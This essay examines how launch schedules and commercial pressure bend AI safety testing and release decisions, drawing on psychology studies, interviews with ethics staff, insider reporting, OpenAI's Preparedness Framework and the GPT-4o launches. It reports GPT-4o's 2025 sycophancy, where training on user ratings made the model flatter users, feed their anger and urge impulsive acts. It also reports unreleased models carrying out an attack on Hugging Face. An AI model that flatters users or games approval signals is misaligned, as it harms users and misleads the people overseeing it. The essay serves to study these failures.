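Real tests often share the same faults, so they aren't fully independent. If the second test tends to repeat the result of the first, fewer than 36% of the unsafe models will get through on a retest, and testing everything twice will catch fewer of them than the table shows. But staff often repair a test before running it again, and if they repair only the faults that made the model look dangerous, more unsafe models will pass. If staff test a flagged model up to five times and release it at the first clear result, 67% of the unsafe models pass.

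### When a small penalty changes the question

Penalizing carelessness may not prevent this, because a small penalty can make people less scrupulous. *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies of dilemmas in which each person is tempted to hold back, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. In two of the studies, people cooperated less under weak penalties than under none. One of these two also suggested that this happened because the penalties led people to see a business decision where they would otherwise have seen an ethical one. This is an early experiment on ethical fading, an idea the two psychologists later developed.

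A small financial penalty could lead people to stop thinking about whom their choices affect. People who leave dirty cups in an office sink know that they are being rude to whoever washes up. If the office introduces a fine of ten cents a cup, someone in a hurry may decide that ten cents is a fair price and stop thinking about the person who washes up. Similarly, if an AI developer took a little off a team's bonus for each skipped safety test, the team could come to see the lost money as a fair price and stop thinking about the people the tests protect.

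Two studies found the lower cooperation, which gives some confidence in the result, but the explanation is open to dispute. Punishment also backfired in an experiment by Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson, who doubt that it did so by driving out good feeling. In their game, people who had the power to punish relied on it and offered lower wages, and the other players responded to this lack of trust by cooperating less. Punishment worked best when it was strong and the punisher had committed to it in advance. Their game differed from the 1999 dilemmas, so it doesn't refute the business-decision explanation, but it does show that a weak penalty can fail for other reasons.

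### Gradual erosion

For years, *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) was the standard laboratory evidence on gradually slipping standards. In its first study, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected other people's estimates of how much money it held. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, so higher estimates paid more, but they risked a $5 penalty if a random check found that they had approved a bad one. The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a sudden jump to about $14. The others saw the estimates climb to $14 by about 40 cents a round. In the last six rounds, when everyone saw identical estimates, the gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group approved 24%.

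In a second study, 74 people gave their own estimates after the figures had risen, and earned money only for estimates close to the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, which suggested that the gradual group's honest opinion of how much was in the jar had shifted.

Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims, which would have illustrated how a team of testers could come to accept more and more crashed runs. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report what they know about the data in their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies, which had not confirmed the original result. According to his entry, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data.

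Other experiments on the slippery slope have had conflicting results. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four in which people were more likely to commit serious corruption when given the chance right away than after committing minor corruption. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes work by Welsh and colleagues, including an experiment with 73 students, which concluded that small misdeeds lead to larger ones. Both concern people's own cheating, whereas Gino and Bazerman studied how people judge the cheating of others. For now, the evidence that standards slip gradually comes mainly from studies of real organizations, such as Vaughan's work on the *Challenger* launch.

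### How far can anyone trust this research?

Experiments done honestly often fail to replicate, so a failed replication alone is no sign of misconduct. But Harvard Business School investigated Gino's work after three academics who write the blog Data Colada raised concerns, and concluded in 2023 that she had committed research misconduct. The allegations concerned four papers, and the 2009 paper was not among them. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data.

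One of the four was a 2012 paper claiming that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. Gino and Bazerman were two of its five authors. The journal retracted it in 2021, after Data Colada found strong signs of fabrication in a field experiment on the mileage that drivers reported to a car insurer. Those data hadn't come from Gino, and Harvard's finding about her concerned a laboratory experiment in the same paper. The paper therefore contained suspect data from two different sources, and its other authors had missed both problems.

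Another famous result failed to replicate, without any such finding about the people behind it. In the original experiment, students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a test, claiming to have solved 1.45 fewer problems than students who had recalled something neutral. In 2018, 25 laboratories published their attempts to repeat the experiment. In the main analysis of 4,674 people, those who received the moral reminder claimed 0.11 more problems, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, Kugler, Noussair and Hatch repeated three of the original studies behind the claim that feeling disgusted makes people behave less ethically. They tested 1,239 participants and found no effect.

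In the results about signatures, commandments and disgust, a small cue was supposed to change how much people cheat, usually when they would have known that they were cheating. The lawsuit and valuation experiments instead study what people sincerely believe after they have taken a side. Gino was not an author of any of these experiments. Spamann has put his data and code online, where anyone can check them.

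Even there, the size of the bias is uncertain. The effect on settlements was much smaller in the 2019 replication, and law students who have just argued a case in front of their classmates may be more biased than a tester working alone. The tester has also had months to form a view of the model, and many conversations with colleagues who want it launched.

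## What do staff at AI developers say about commercial goals and safety?

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former members of "responsible AI" teams, which look for ways that a company's AI products might harm people. The interviewees mostly found product teams friendly and willing to help, until the interviewees' advice risked delaying a launch. One said of ethics work that "no one was antagonistic to it," but teams told her that they had no time and had to get the product out.

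Leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind, and companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users. One intern had to look for proof that restraining his company's platform would cost less than not restraining it, but he never saw any. The company reorganized so often that he had three bosses in three months, and he couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried.

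Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director at a large company who didn't work on ethics. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, and such problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The interview doesn't show whether he had a blind spot or knew about the criticism and chose not to discuss it with a stranger.

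Some ethics staff cope by avoiding the word "ethics". One told Ali and colleagues that she rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offers to help teams make a better product. This tactic is sensible but encourages the ethical fading that Tenbrunsel and Messick described, since a team can fix the problem without discussing who might get hurt. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports similar accounts from interviews with 26 ethics professionals at eight American companies. They made the most progress when they could present a problem as one of product quality or legal compliance. Harms that don't break rules or bother customers are hard to present in either way, so they tend to go unaddressed.

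The same interviewees had little formal power. One worked on a team that had its own engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find other teams to work with. The teams that agreed were often already interested in ethics. A team that badly needed checking could presumably decline by saying it was busy. The tester has more power than these interviewees on paper, because her company's safety framework makes her result a condition of the launch.

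### Who took part in the studies?

Other studies of technology workers point the same way but are weaker or further from the subject. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who build or oversee AI systems. They said they had to defend fairness work against deadlines and budgets, and some had strong personal ethics but little power to act on them. Malone-Gawu used a theory that led her to look for institutional pressure and mental shortcuts from the start, so it isn't surprising that she found both.

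Widder and colleagues (2023) studied software engineers' ethical concerns and what they could do about them. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), which Widder co-wrote, the engineers worried mostly about how other people would use what they built, which they could seldom influence, and less about its design. This matters for release decisions because much of the danger from a capable model depends on its users.

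Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents ranked six job factors by importance, putting pay first and ethical concerns last. The researchers then pointed out any mismatch between respondents' stated worries and the companies they had applied to. Among those who had applied to a company involved in an activity that worried them, 55% said this information made them less likely to apply for jobs there. About a fifth of those who wouldn't change their minds said the salary and prestige outweighed their concern. Respondents had no shares to lose yet, so equity can't explain these answers.

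| Study | Participants | Date | How close to advanced AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 25, mostly ethics staff at technology and consulting firms | Published 2023 | The wider industry, with firms of about 6,000 employees or more |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 ethics professionals at eight companies | February to July 2023 | Business software and social media companies |
| Malone-Gawu | Nine practitioners | Published 2025 | The wider industry, including start-ups and public research |
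| Abdalla and colleagues | 129 students and recent graduates | Published 2026 | Job seekers, many of whom applied to large technology companies |

None of these studies set out to cover the developers of the most capable models. Anthropic was too small to be included in the first study. The larger firms may include Google or Meta, but the interviewees mostly dealt with problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users. Their job was also to raise objections, so they would naturally notice when others ignored them. A product manager might remember the same meetings as vague requests that arrived a week before launch. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees conceded that much of the annoyance came from ethics reviews happening too late.

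### Surveys of AI companies' staff

No survey seems to have asked a random sample of staff at the leading developers about commercial goals and safety. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) comes closer than most. It reports a survey sent to 92 experts from these companies, universities and civil society, 51 of whom replied. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) But the survey asked them what the companies should do, which reveals little about what they themselves would do days before a launch.

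*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) describes a survey by the firm Movchan Agency, which found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Fear of an industry blacklist was a reason for 42%, and fear of losing equity was a reason for 40%.

The 82% figure is weak evidence. "AI workers" could mean anyone from a researcher at OpenAI to a programmer who adds a chatbot to a shopping site. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so someone who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass counts the same as someone who hid a worry about a dangerous model. Even with these flaws fixed, the survey would miss people who never noticed a problem.

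The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed a survey for insiders that addresses another difficulty, knowing who is answering. The survey includes trivial questions that only someone inside the industry could get right, and checks for contradictory answers. Its topics include the barriers to speaking up. AIWI's earlier interviews suggest that such a survey is needed. *Call on AI Companies*, its appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many current and former insiders don't know, understand or trust the internal channels for raising concerns, though it is also a campaign document.

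### What insiders tell reporters

Journalists have had closer access to the leading developers than academics have. For *AI employees sound alarm*, published on Axios five days after Anthropic listed its shares, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. She reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe those models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

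OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us." It pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

Anthropic's first point is a good one. Unreleased models carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so a developer can harm outsiders without launching anything. But neither reply addresses whether staff trust the people in charge. The staff were mostly predicting what executives would do, which isn't evidence that anyone has already traded safety for profit. There is some evidence the other way. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had slowed parts of its model development and paused some internal training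 because of safety concerns.

Four days after the Axios story, Fortune published *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, in which three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026) that Anthropic had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early staff had come from the AI safety community. Some prominent members of that community now regard the company as a threat, and one former OpenAI safety researcher told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic responded that it was still trying to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as sales.

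A company's culture probably changes when it grows this fast, but it is harder to learn from former employees whether it has changed for the worse. They saw more than an outsider could, but they can't report on what happened after they left, and they may have left because they disliked the changes. Colleagues who liked the changes have less reason to talk to a journalist.

In September, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned in public over the dangers of AI. *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, by Isaac and Conger, quotes a message that one of his colleagues wrote in a group chat seen by the New York Times: "It's what we've all been saying." This is better evidence than a public statement because the writer was addressing colleagues and had no obvious reason to perform for the press. But "we" may refer only to the people in the chat, and people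 tend to join group chats with colleagues who share their worries.

The Irish Times' version of the same story, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), drew on accounts from a dozen employees across several companies. Nine of them said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do. The story also reported that companies hesitated to slow down because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, they feared that an agreement to pause would break competition law, and Chinese rivals were catching up.

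The concern predates the IPOs, though they may have added to it. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a report commissioned by the US government. One of the report's authors said that the level of concern among workers at leading AI companies was "difficult to overstate".

### Can responsible people run an irresponsible company?

Mills's sources could be right about their employer even if everyone who works there is decent. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on the forum LessWrong, begins by arguing that a company can't lose more than everything it has, so in purely financial terms the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. Suppose a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of a fifth of its market. If its value depends on its market share, the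 gamble costs it 10% of its value on average and the safe choice costs it 20%, so a company that cared only about money would gamble.

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* lists ways an AI company could act irresponsibly even if its employees wouldn't want it to. The company might hire people who sincerely believe that the risk is small. It might divide the worrying facts between teams that never talk to each other. Or it might replace anyone who objects, so that potential objectors expect to lose their jobs without changing anything. Nobody has to plan any of this. The post offers these as possibilities and allows that the overall effect inside real companies could even favor responsible behavior.

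Selective hiring can produce a large error without any dishonesty. Suppose the true risk is 10% and 100 qualified engineers each estimate it. Twenty engineers give each of the estimates 1%, 4%, 10%, 16% and 19%, so their average is exactly right. If none of them will join a company whose work they think carries a risk above 5%, only the 40 with the lowest estimates will apply, and their average is 2.5%. The company's staff will then sincerely believe the risk is a quarter of its true size. Taking away their shares in the company wouldn't correct this error, because the shares didn't influence their estimates.

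The experiments on lawsuits and company valuations ruled this out by design, so they can't show how common it is. An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied with his own impression. He thought selective hiring was "very real". He wrote that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who join and care a lot often leave because of the stress. He doubted that dividing information between teams mattered much, since learning what other teams know probably wouldn't make many people more worried. He guessed that most of his colleagues don't take the risk of extinction seriously, and that perhaps most don't really take AGI seriously either.

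Another commenter found this insane, given that the heads of these companies say publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Leogao thought it was normal, because for most people a job is just a job, and the average Amazon employee probably has no firm view on the future of delivery drones. He added that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and that newcomers from Google or Amazon brought their old employers' habits.

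This is one person's account, and he called his list a guess, but he was describing his own workplace and wasn't accusing it of anything. He also said that alignment work (research on making AI systems do what people intend) gets a big boost at OpenAI if it makes models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. That closely resembles what Ahlawat and colleagues heard at ordinary technology companies, which suggests that their findings apply at least partly to AI developers.

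Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks the risk is high may join a company to reduce it, as many of Anthropic's early employees did. A company that recruits this way could end up with staff who overestimate the danger. If it later hires thousands of people who mainly want a good job, the average view will shift even if nobody changes their mind.

### What does everyone else think?

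The unconcerned majority Leogao describes and the alarmed insiders Mills describes could easily work at the same company. Thirty people would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's staff alone. If only one employee in ten were seriously worried, but worried employees were twenty times as likely as the others to talk to a reporter, more than two-thirds of the reporter's sources would be worried. The reporter could quote them all accurately and still give readers the wrong idea of what most staff think.

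The Business Times reports that more than 1,000 staff across the major AI companies signed a petition in July calling for a way to slow the pace of development. That is too many to dismiss as a few malcontents, but it is still a minority, since 1,000 people would be less than a fifth of Anthropic's current workforce alone. The number of signatures is a rough minimum for how many staff agreed with the petition, because some who agreed must have feared the consequences of signing, disliked the wording or never got round to it.

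Some of the staff who are worried hold senior positions. Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek article that draws on Reuters, names three people at OpenAI who voiced concern under their own names while still working there. One was its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed that leading companies should be ready to coordinate a voluntary slowdown. People with his standing can speak more freely than a new tester on a work visa, so their openness is weak evidence of how safe such a tester would feel speaking up.

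Extinction doesn't seem to be a common preoccupation among AI researchers in general. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyzed the concerns of nearly 4,000 of them. Most wrote about more everyday problems, and 10.6% of the answers mentioned malicious use. But few of these researchers work on the most advanced models, and some may think extinction is possible without listing it as a concern.

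Staff may also underestimate how concerned their colleagues are. In Abdalla and colleagues' survey, 22% of the final-year students and recent graduates were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but only 1% thought that people in their field typically felt that way. The gap may partly reflect who chose to answer the survey. If something similar happens at AI developers, everyone in a meeting could be worried, but because nobody says so, each person could conclude that they are the only one.

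### "Someone else would build it"

Leogao says that his colleagues certainly do use this argument, which has one part about the employee ("if I didn't do it, someone else would") and one about the company ("if OpenAI stopped, another company would"). The students in Abdalla and colleagues' survey often relied on the first part too. Bandura would recognize the argument as a way of shedding responsibility, but it could still be correct.

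The part about the employee holds if the company could quickly find someone equally good who would do the work no more carefully. That is probably true for many engineers, but it is less plausible for the most sought-after researchers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a paper on how rival developers could cooperate, notes that these companies attract leading talent with ever-growing pay packages, and companies don't usually pay such sums to people they could quickly replace. The excuse is therefore weakest for the people with the most money at stake.

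The claim about the company holds only if a rival is close behind and would do much the same thing. Even then, a few months' delay could be valuable if someone used the time to build better safeguards. And even if one employee's refusal would change nothing, a thousand employees refusing together might, but nobody finds out if each of them stays because the others would stay anyway.

Being replaceable is a particularly bad reason to sign off a safety test. If a tester approves a model because a colleague would have approved it anyway, readers can't learn anything about the model from her signature.

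### "Better us than them"

Anthropic's existence rests partly on this argument. Its founders left OpenAI in large part because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, according to several former employees who spoke to Nolan. The argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than the rival that would otherwise take its place, and stays so under pressure. It must also take business from that rival rather than just add another competitor to the market.

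Some invented figures show why the last condition matters. Suppose two companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.75%. If a more careful company with a 2% chance replaces one of them, the combined chance falls to 6.9%. If it instead joins both as a third competitor, the combined chance rises to 11.6%.

The careful company could still do good by setting an example, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". If its entry led both rivals to cut their own chance of disaster from 5% to about 4%, the total would return to what it was before the company entered, and a larger cut would be a net gain. If the competition instead made the rivals hurry, so that each one's chance rose to 6%, the total would be 13.4%. An honest employee at the careful company needs a view about which of these is happening, and she can't get it by observing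 how careful her own colleagues are.

Staff at rival companies tend to make the same claim. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes similarly public-spirited statements of purpose from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought the reasoning sensible for anyone who knows their company will use its power well, but found it worrying that so many people at so many companies believe this about their own.

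Staff at rival AI companies can't all work for the most responsible one. Yet the argument for a company to keep developing AI requires only that it be more responsible than whichever rival would gain if it withdrew. If five companies were ranked, four would be better than the last, but people at the last one also say theirs is better. An employee who knows only that her counterparts elsewhere are equally confident in their companies should be somewhat less confident in her own. She would have better grounds for confidence if she had worked at more than one of the companies, or if people at rival firms also ranked hers highly. Working at two companies doesn't always lead to a preference, however. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both of gambling with people's lives.

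### "We need to be at the frontier to have influence"

A company with a leading model gets invited to advise governments, can test safeguards on the systems that matter most, and can show its rivals that a precaution is cheap. Amodei makes a version of this argument in his remark about driving from the front of the pack. Employees make a similar argument, that they can do more good by staying than by leaving.

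Both versions of the argument depend on someone eventually using the influence, even when that means giving something up. A company that never gives up a sale for safety gains only sales from its position. The employee's version is sound if she can change decisions and would object when it mattered. Pachocki could plausibly claim both. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. This suggests that pressure from insiders can have some effect, though the Hugging Face attack had also changed the mood. The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had a much weaker case, because product teams could usually ignore them.

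Trying to keep influence can also change what an employee wants. If managers reward safety research that also improves the product, a researcher who wants to stay influential will gradually move towards that kind of research. After several years she may have plenty of influence but no longer want to use it for what she joined to do. It would help if she wrote down, when she joined, which decisions she would oppose and what would make her leave.

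### "China will get there first"

According to Isaac and Conger, Chinese start-ups have already produced competitive models. One argument against slowing down is that American companies would lose the lead to developers whom neither the US government nor the American industry can restrain. This is a serious reason to hesitate over a long pause by one country alone. It assumes that Chinese developers are close behind, that they would keep going, and that their winning would be worse than an American company winning with fewer precautions. Staff seldom have good information about whether Chinese developers would keep going, and which outcome would be worse is partly a political judgment.

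The argument is much weaker when the delay is short. If the American lead were six months, a three-week delay to repeat a test would use up about a ninth of it. A series of such delays would add up, but the company can keep working on its next model while a release is delayed. And if competition with China were a reason never to delay, the company would have to launch even a model that everybody there thought was dangerous.

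Rival American companies reason about each other in much the same way. Reporter.gr describes deep distrust between Altman and Amodei and, following Reuters, asks whether any company in the race can risk being the first to slow down. A Chinese researcher could presumably cite American competition as a reason not to slow down, too.

Executives may reasonably consider China when they decide whether to launch. But if a tester has already softened her report because of China, the executives will unknowingly count that factor twice.

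## How can a release decision hide the trade-off it makes?

The executives who approve a new model at OpenAI rely on a recommendation, which is based on a report of tests that other people chose and ran. People at each step can work carefully and still leave something out, so the executives may accept a risk that nobody has described to them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out most of this procedure. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Suppose the tester with nine days left works under the 2025 framework. We can then follow the release decision, including how her result is handled, from the choice of launch date to the final sign-off.

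### Setting the date

Product managers and executives at her company chose the launch date two months ago, before anyone had tested the finished model. They considered what rivals were planning, when customers wanted the model and how much revenue it would bring. They allowed two weeks for safety tests, which is enough only if nothing unexpected happens.

That schedule leaves no time for unexpected problems, which the tests exist to find. When the software crashes, three more weeks of testing count as a delay, and the tester has to justify them. If the executives had waited for the results before choosing a date, those three weeks would have been part of the work, and anyone who wanted to skip them would have had to explain why.

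OpenAI's framework doesn't set a minimum time for testing. In 2025 CNBC spoke to more than a dozen AI professionals, some of them former employees of the leading companies, who described tightening schedules and a fear of falling behind. These are impressions from people who agreed to talk to a reporter, and they don't show which tests a company dropped. CNBC also reported, and outsiders could check, that Google released its Gemini 2.5 model in March 2025 and published no model card for weeks. A model card describes how a model works, its limits and its dangers. People were using Gemini 2.5 before anyone outside Google could read about its tests, though Google may well have finished them on time.

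### Choosing what to test

OpenAI tracks three kinds of danger under the framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new, meaning that older tools couldn't cause it, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

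These criteria keep attention on the worst outcomes. They also exclude slow harms and harms that nobody knows how to measure, such as a chatbot gradually making lonely people more isolated. OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms, but the criteria would exclude this one from the framework's reports before anyone had tested for it.

Several teams then share the work on each danger. The tester's team measures whether the model can break into networks, and another team watches customers for signs of misuse. The tester worries less about her ambiguous result because the monitoring team should catch anyone who uses the model for an attack. The monitoring team has settled for light checks because it heard that the model can't break into well-defended networks, so each team is relying on work that the other hasn't done.

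Widder and Nafus (2023) found similar reasoning across the industry when they interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, open-source projects and universities for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*. AI systems combine many ready-made pieces of software, and the engineers often saw the questions in ethics guidelines as beyond their power or outside their job. They tended to leave such questions to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain. The study didn't examine release decisions at the leading developers, but two teams at the same developer can just as easily leave a problem to each other.

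Chen, Storchan and Kurshan (2021), in *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, describe the same problem within companies. They write that access rights prevent most employees from seeing more than part of a model, and that the few people who make the decisions come mostly from the business side. Two of the three researchers had experience inside a large company, the bank J.P. Morgan, but they wrote a position paper and collected no data on this point.

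Dividing a risk can also make it look smaller. Suppose ten teams each check a different way a release could cause a disaster, and each may approve a risk of up to 1%. If every team finds a risk just under 1%, all ten approve. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%, which the company might have refused to accept if anyone had calculated it.

Under OpenAI's framework, staff have that job, at least for the dangers it tracks. They compile a Safeguards Report, in which they list the ways a release could cause severe harm, match a safeguard to each and estimate the remaining risk. But if a model seems below the threshold, OpenAI's reviewers can recommend taking no further action, and nobody has to write the report. The tester's sentence therefore also determines whether anyone looks at the whole risk.

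Even well-informed outsiders may not know who examines the trade-off. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July and divided the work between other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team.

### Comparing the results with a threshold

Under the framework, every covered model first goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may be dangerous. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper research, such as testing by human experts.

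Suppose the tester's company treats a break-in rate of 25% as the warning sign, and the software crashed in five of her twenty runs. Whether the model passes depends on how she counts the crashes.

| How she counts the five crashed runs | Break-in rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model would have failed | 2 of 20, or 10% | Pass |
| Leave them out | 2 of 15, or 13% | Pass |
| The model would have broken in | 7 of 20, or 35% | Fail |

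Only 15 runs remain if the crashes are left out, which looks like the fairest choice. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate is then about 2% to 40%, so the data can't show whether the model is above or below the 25% line. Anyone who reads only the word "pass" won't learn of this uncertainty.

Even a perfect measurement would lose information when reduced to pass or fail. With a threshold of 25%, a model that breaks in 24% of the time and a model that never does would both pass, and the company could launch both with the same safeguards. Whoever chose the threshold decided how much risk was acceptable, perhaps a year earlier and with a weaker model in mind. By launch week, people ask only whether the score is above 25%. That really is a technical question, which makes ethical fading easy.

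OpenAI's first framework had four levels of danger, from Low to Critical, and the 2025 version has only High and Critical. OpenAI said the lower two hadn't affected what it did in practice. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on LessWrong, replied that the lower levels had still helped people think about how dangerous different models were, because the levels formed a scale. With two levels, a model can come much closer to High without any change in its label.

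When OpenAI applies its thresholds, the final determination reflects "holistic judgment" as well as test results. Its staff treat the result of any one round of testing as the least a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. This discretion lets a careful group stop a model whose scores look fine, but a hopeful group can use it to explain away a bad score, much as the tester examined only the runs she didn't like.

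### Writing the summary

The tester's manager cuts her six pages of notes to a paragraph for the report, and someone else cuts that paragraph to a line for the executives: "Cyber: below threshold, some test instability." The line is accurate but incomplete. On the same page, the product team reports that trial users preferred the new model by 54% to 46% and that a three-week delay would cost $30 million in sales.

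The $30 million is a forecast that could easily be wrong by half, and the "test instability" could mean that the model is over the limit. But an executive who wants to follow the evidence will be drawn to the $30 million because it is a number. The tester would do better to write, "The true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, and our limit is 25%." That is also only one line, and it would be hard to mistake for a minor technical complaint.

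An experienced tester may be able to say only that a model seems odd, not how likely it is that something is wrong or how bad it would be. Because she can't quantify her doubt, it is easy to leave out of a summary, and easy to overrule if it stays in.

### Signing

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has named, makes the decision. The same person appoints the group's members for a year at a time and can decide without consulting them. OpenAI acknowledges that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

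Other developers have left the final decision to senior management. OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Under the version of that policy in force in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left approval to a corporate governance body that it didn't name.

There are good reasons for executives to make the decision, since safety staff know more about what could go wrong than about what customers would gain, and someone has to weigh both and answer for the result. Advice can also influence executives if ignoring it would embarrass them. OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, with some limits for sensitive information, so a chief executive who overruled the group might have to explain the decision to staff.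 But advisers who hold shares and hope for reappointment are not independent in Thompson's sense, and they may soften their advice before giving it.

OpenAI makes its chief executive responsible for "accepting any residual risks", which describes the trade-off honestly. But a chief executive can knowingly accept only the risks included in the summary they are given. If five test runs crashed and the summary says only "below threshold", signing looks like a formality, and the chief executive may never learn about the crashes.

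### The GPT-4o launch of May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, then its main model, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the tests for catastrophic risks took one week. A member of the team that ran them told the newspaper that a week was enough but admitted that the schedule was squeezed. The company said it hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

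The Wall Street Journal later reported that researchers had been asked for more thorough tests than originally planned and had nine days to do them. According to its sources, an analysis after the launch found that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's safety report, published in August, rated persuasion a medium risk, a level at which the company's rules permitted release.

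Critics and defenders of the launch agree that time was short, which is good evidence that leaders set a date before they had results. It is much less certain that the hurry let a danger through. The Journal's account of the later analysis comes closest to showing that it did, but it relies on unnamed sources and is hard to reconcile with the published rating. The staff who complained had noticed the problem, so a blind spot can't explain their part in the launch. The accounts contain little evidence about whether the leaders had a blind spot.

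### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Much more is known about a later update to the same model, because OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score and changed how the model used memory and fresh information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main scoring signal, which had been limiting flattery.

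The combined model then went through four kinds of review. Staff ran automated tests of its abilities and personality. Experienced model designers chatted with it at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users. Finally, a small number of real users tried the model, and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of people using the old model. Nobody ran a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

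The automated tests looked good, and users liked the model, but some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their doubts, but launched it because of the users' response. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. OpenAI wrote that week that launching the update had been "the wrong call."

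The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win thumbs-up ratings and then counted such ratings among the signs that the model was good. Users would have liked either a better model or a flattering one, so their approval couldn't show which they had. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have measured approval more precisely but had the same problem. Of the four reviews, only the vibe check found any sign of the fault.

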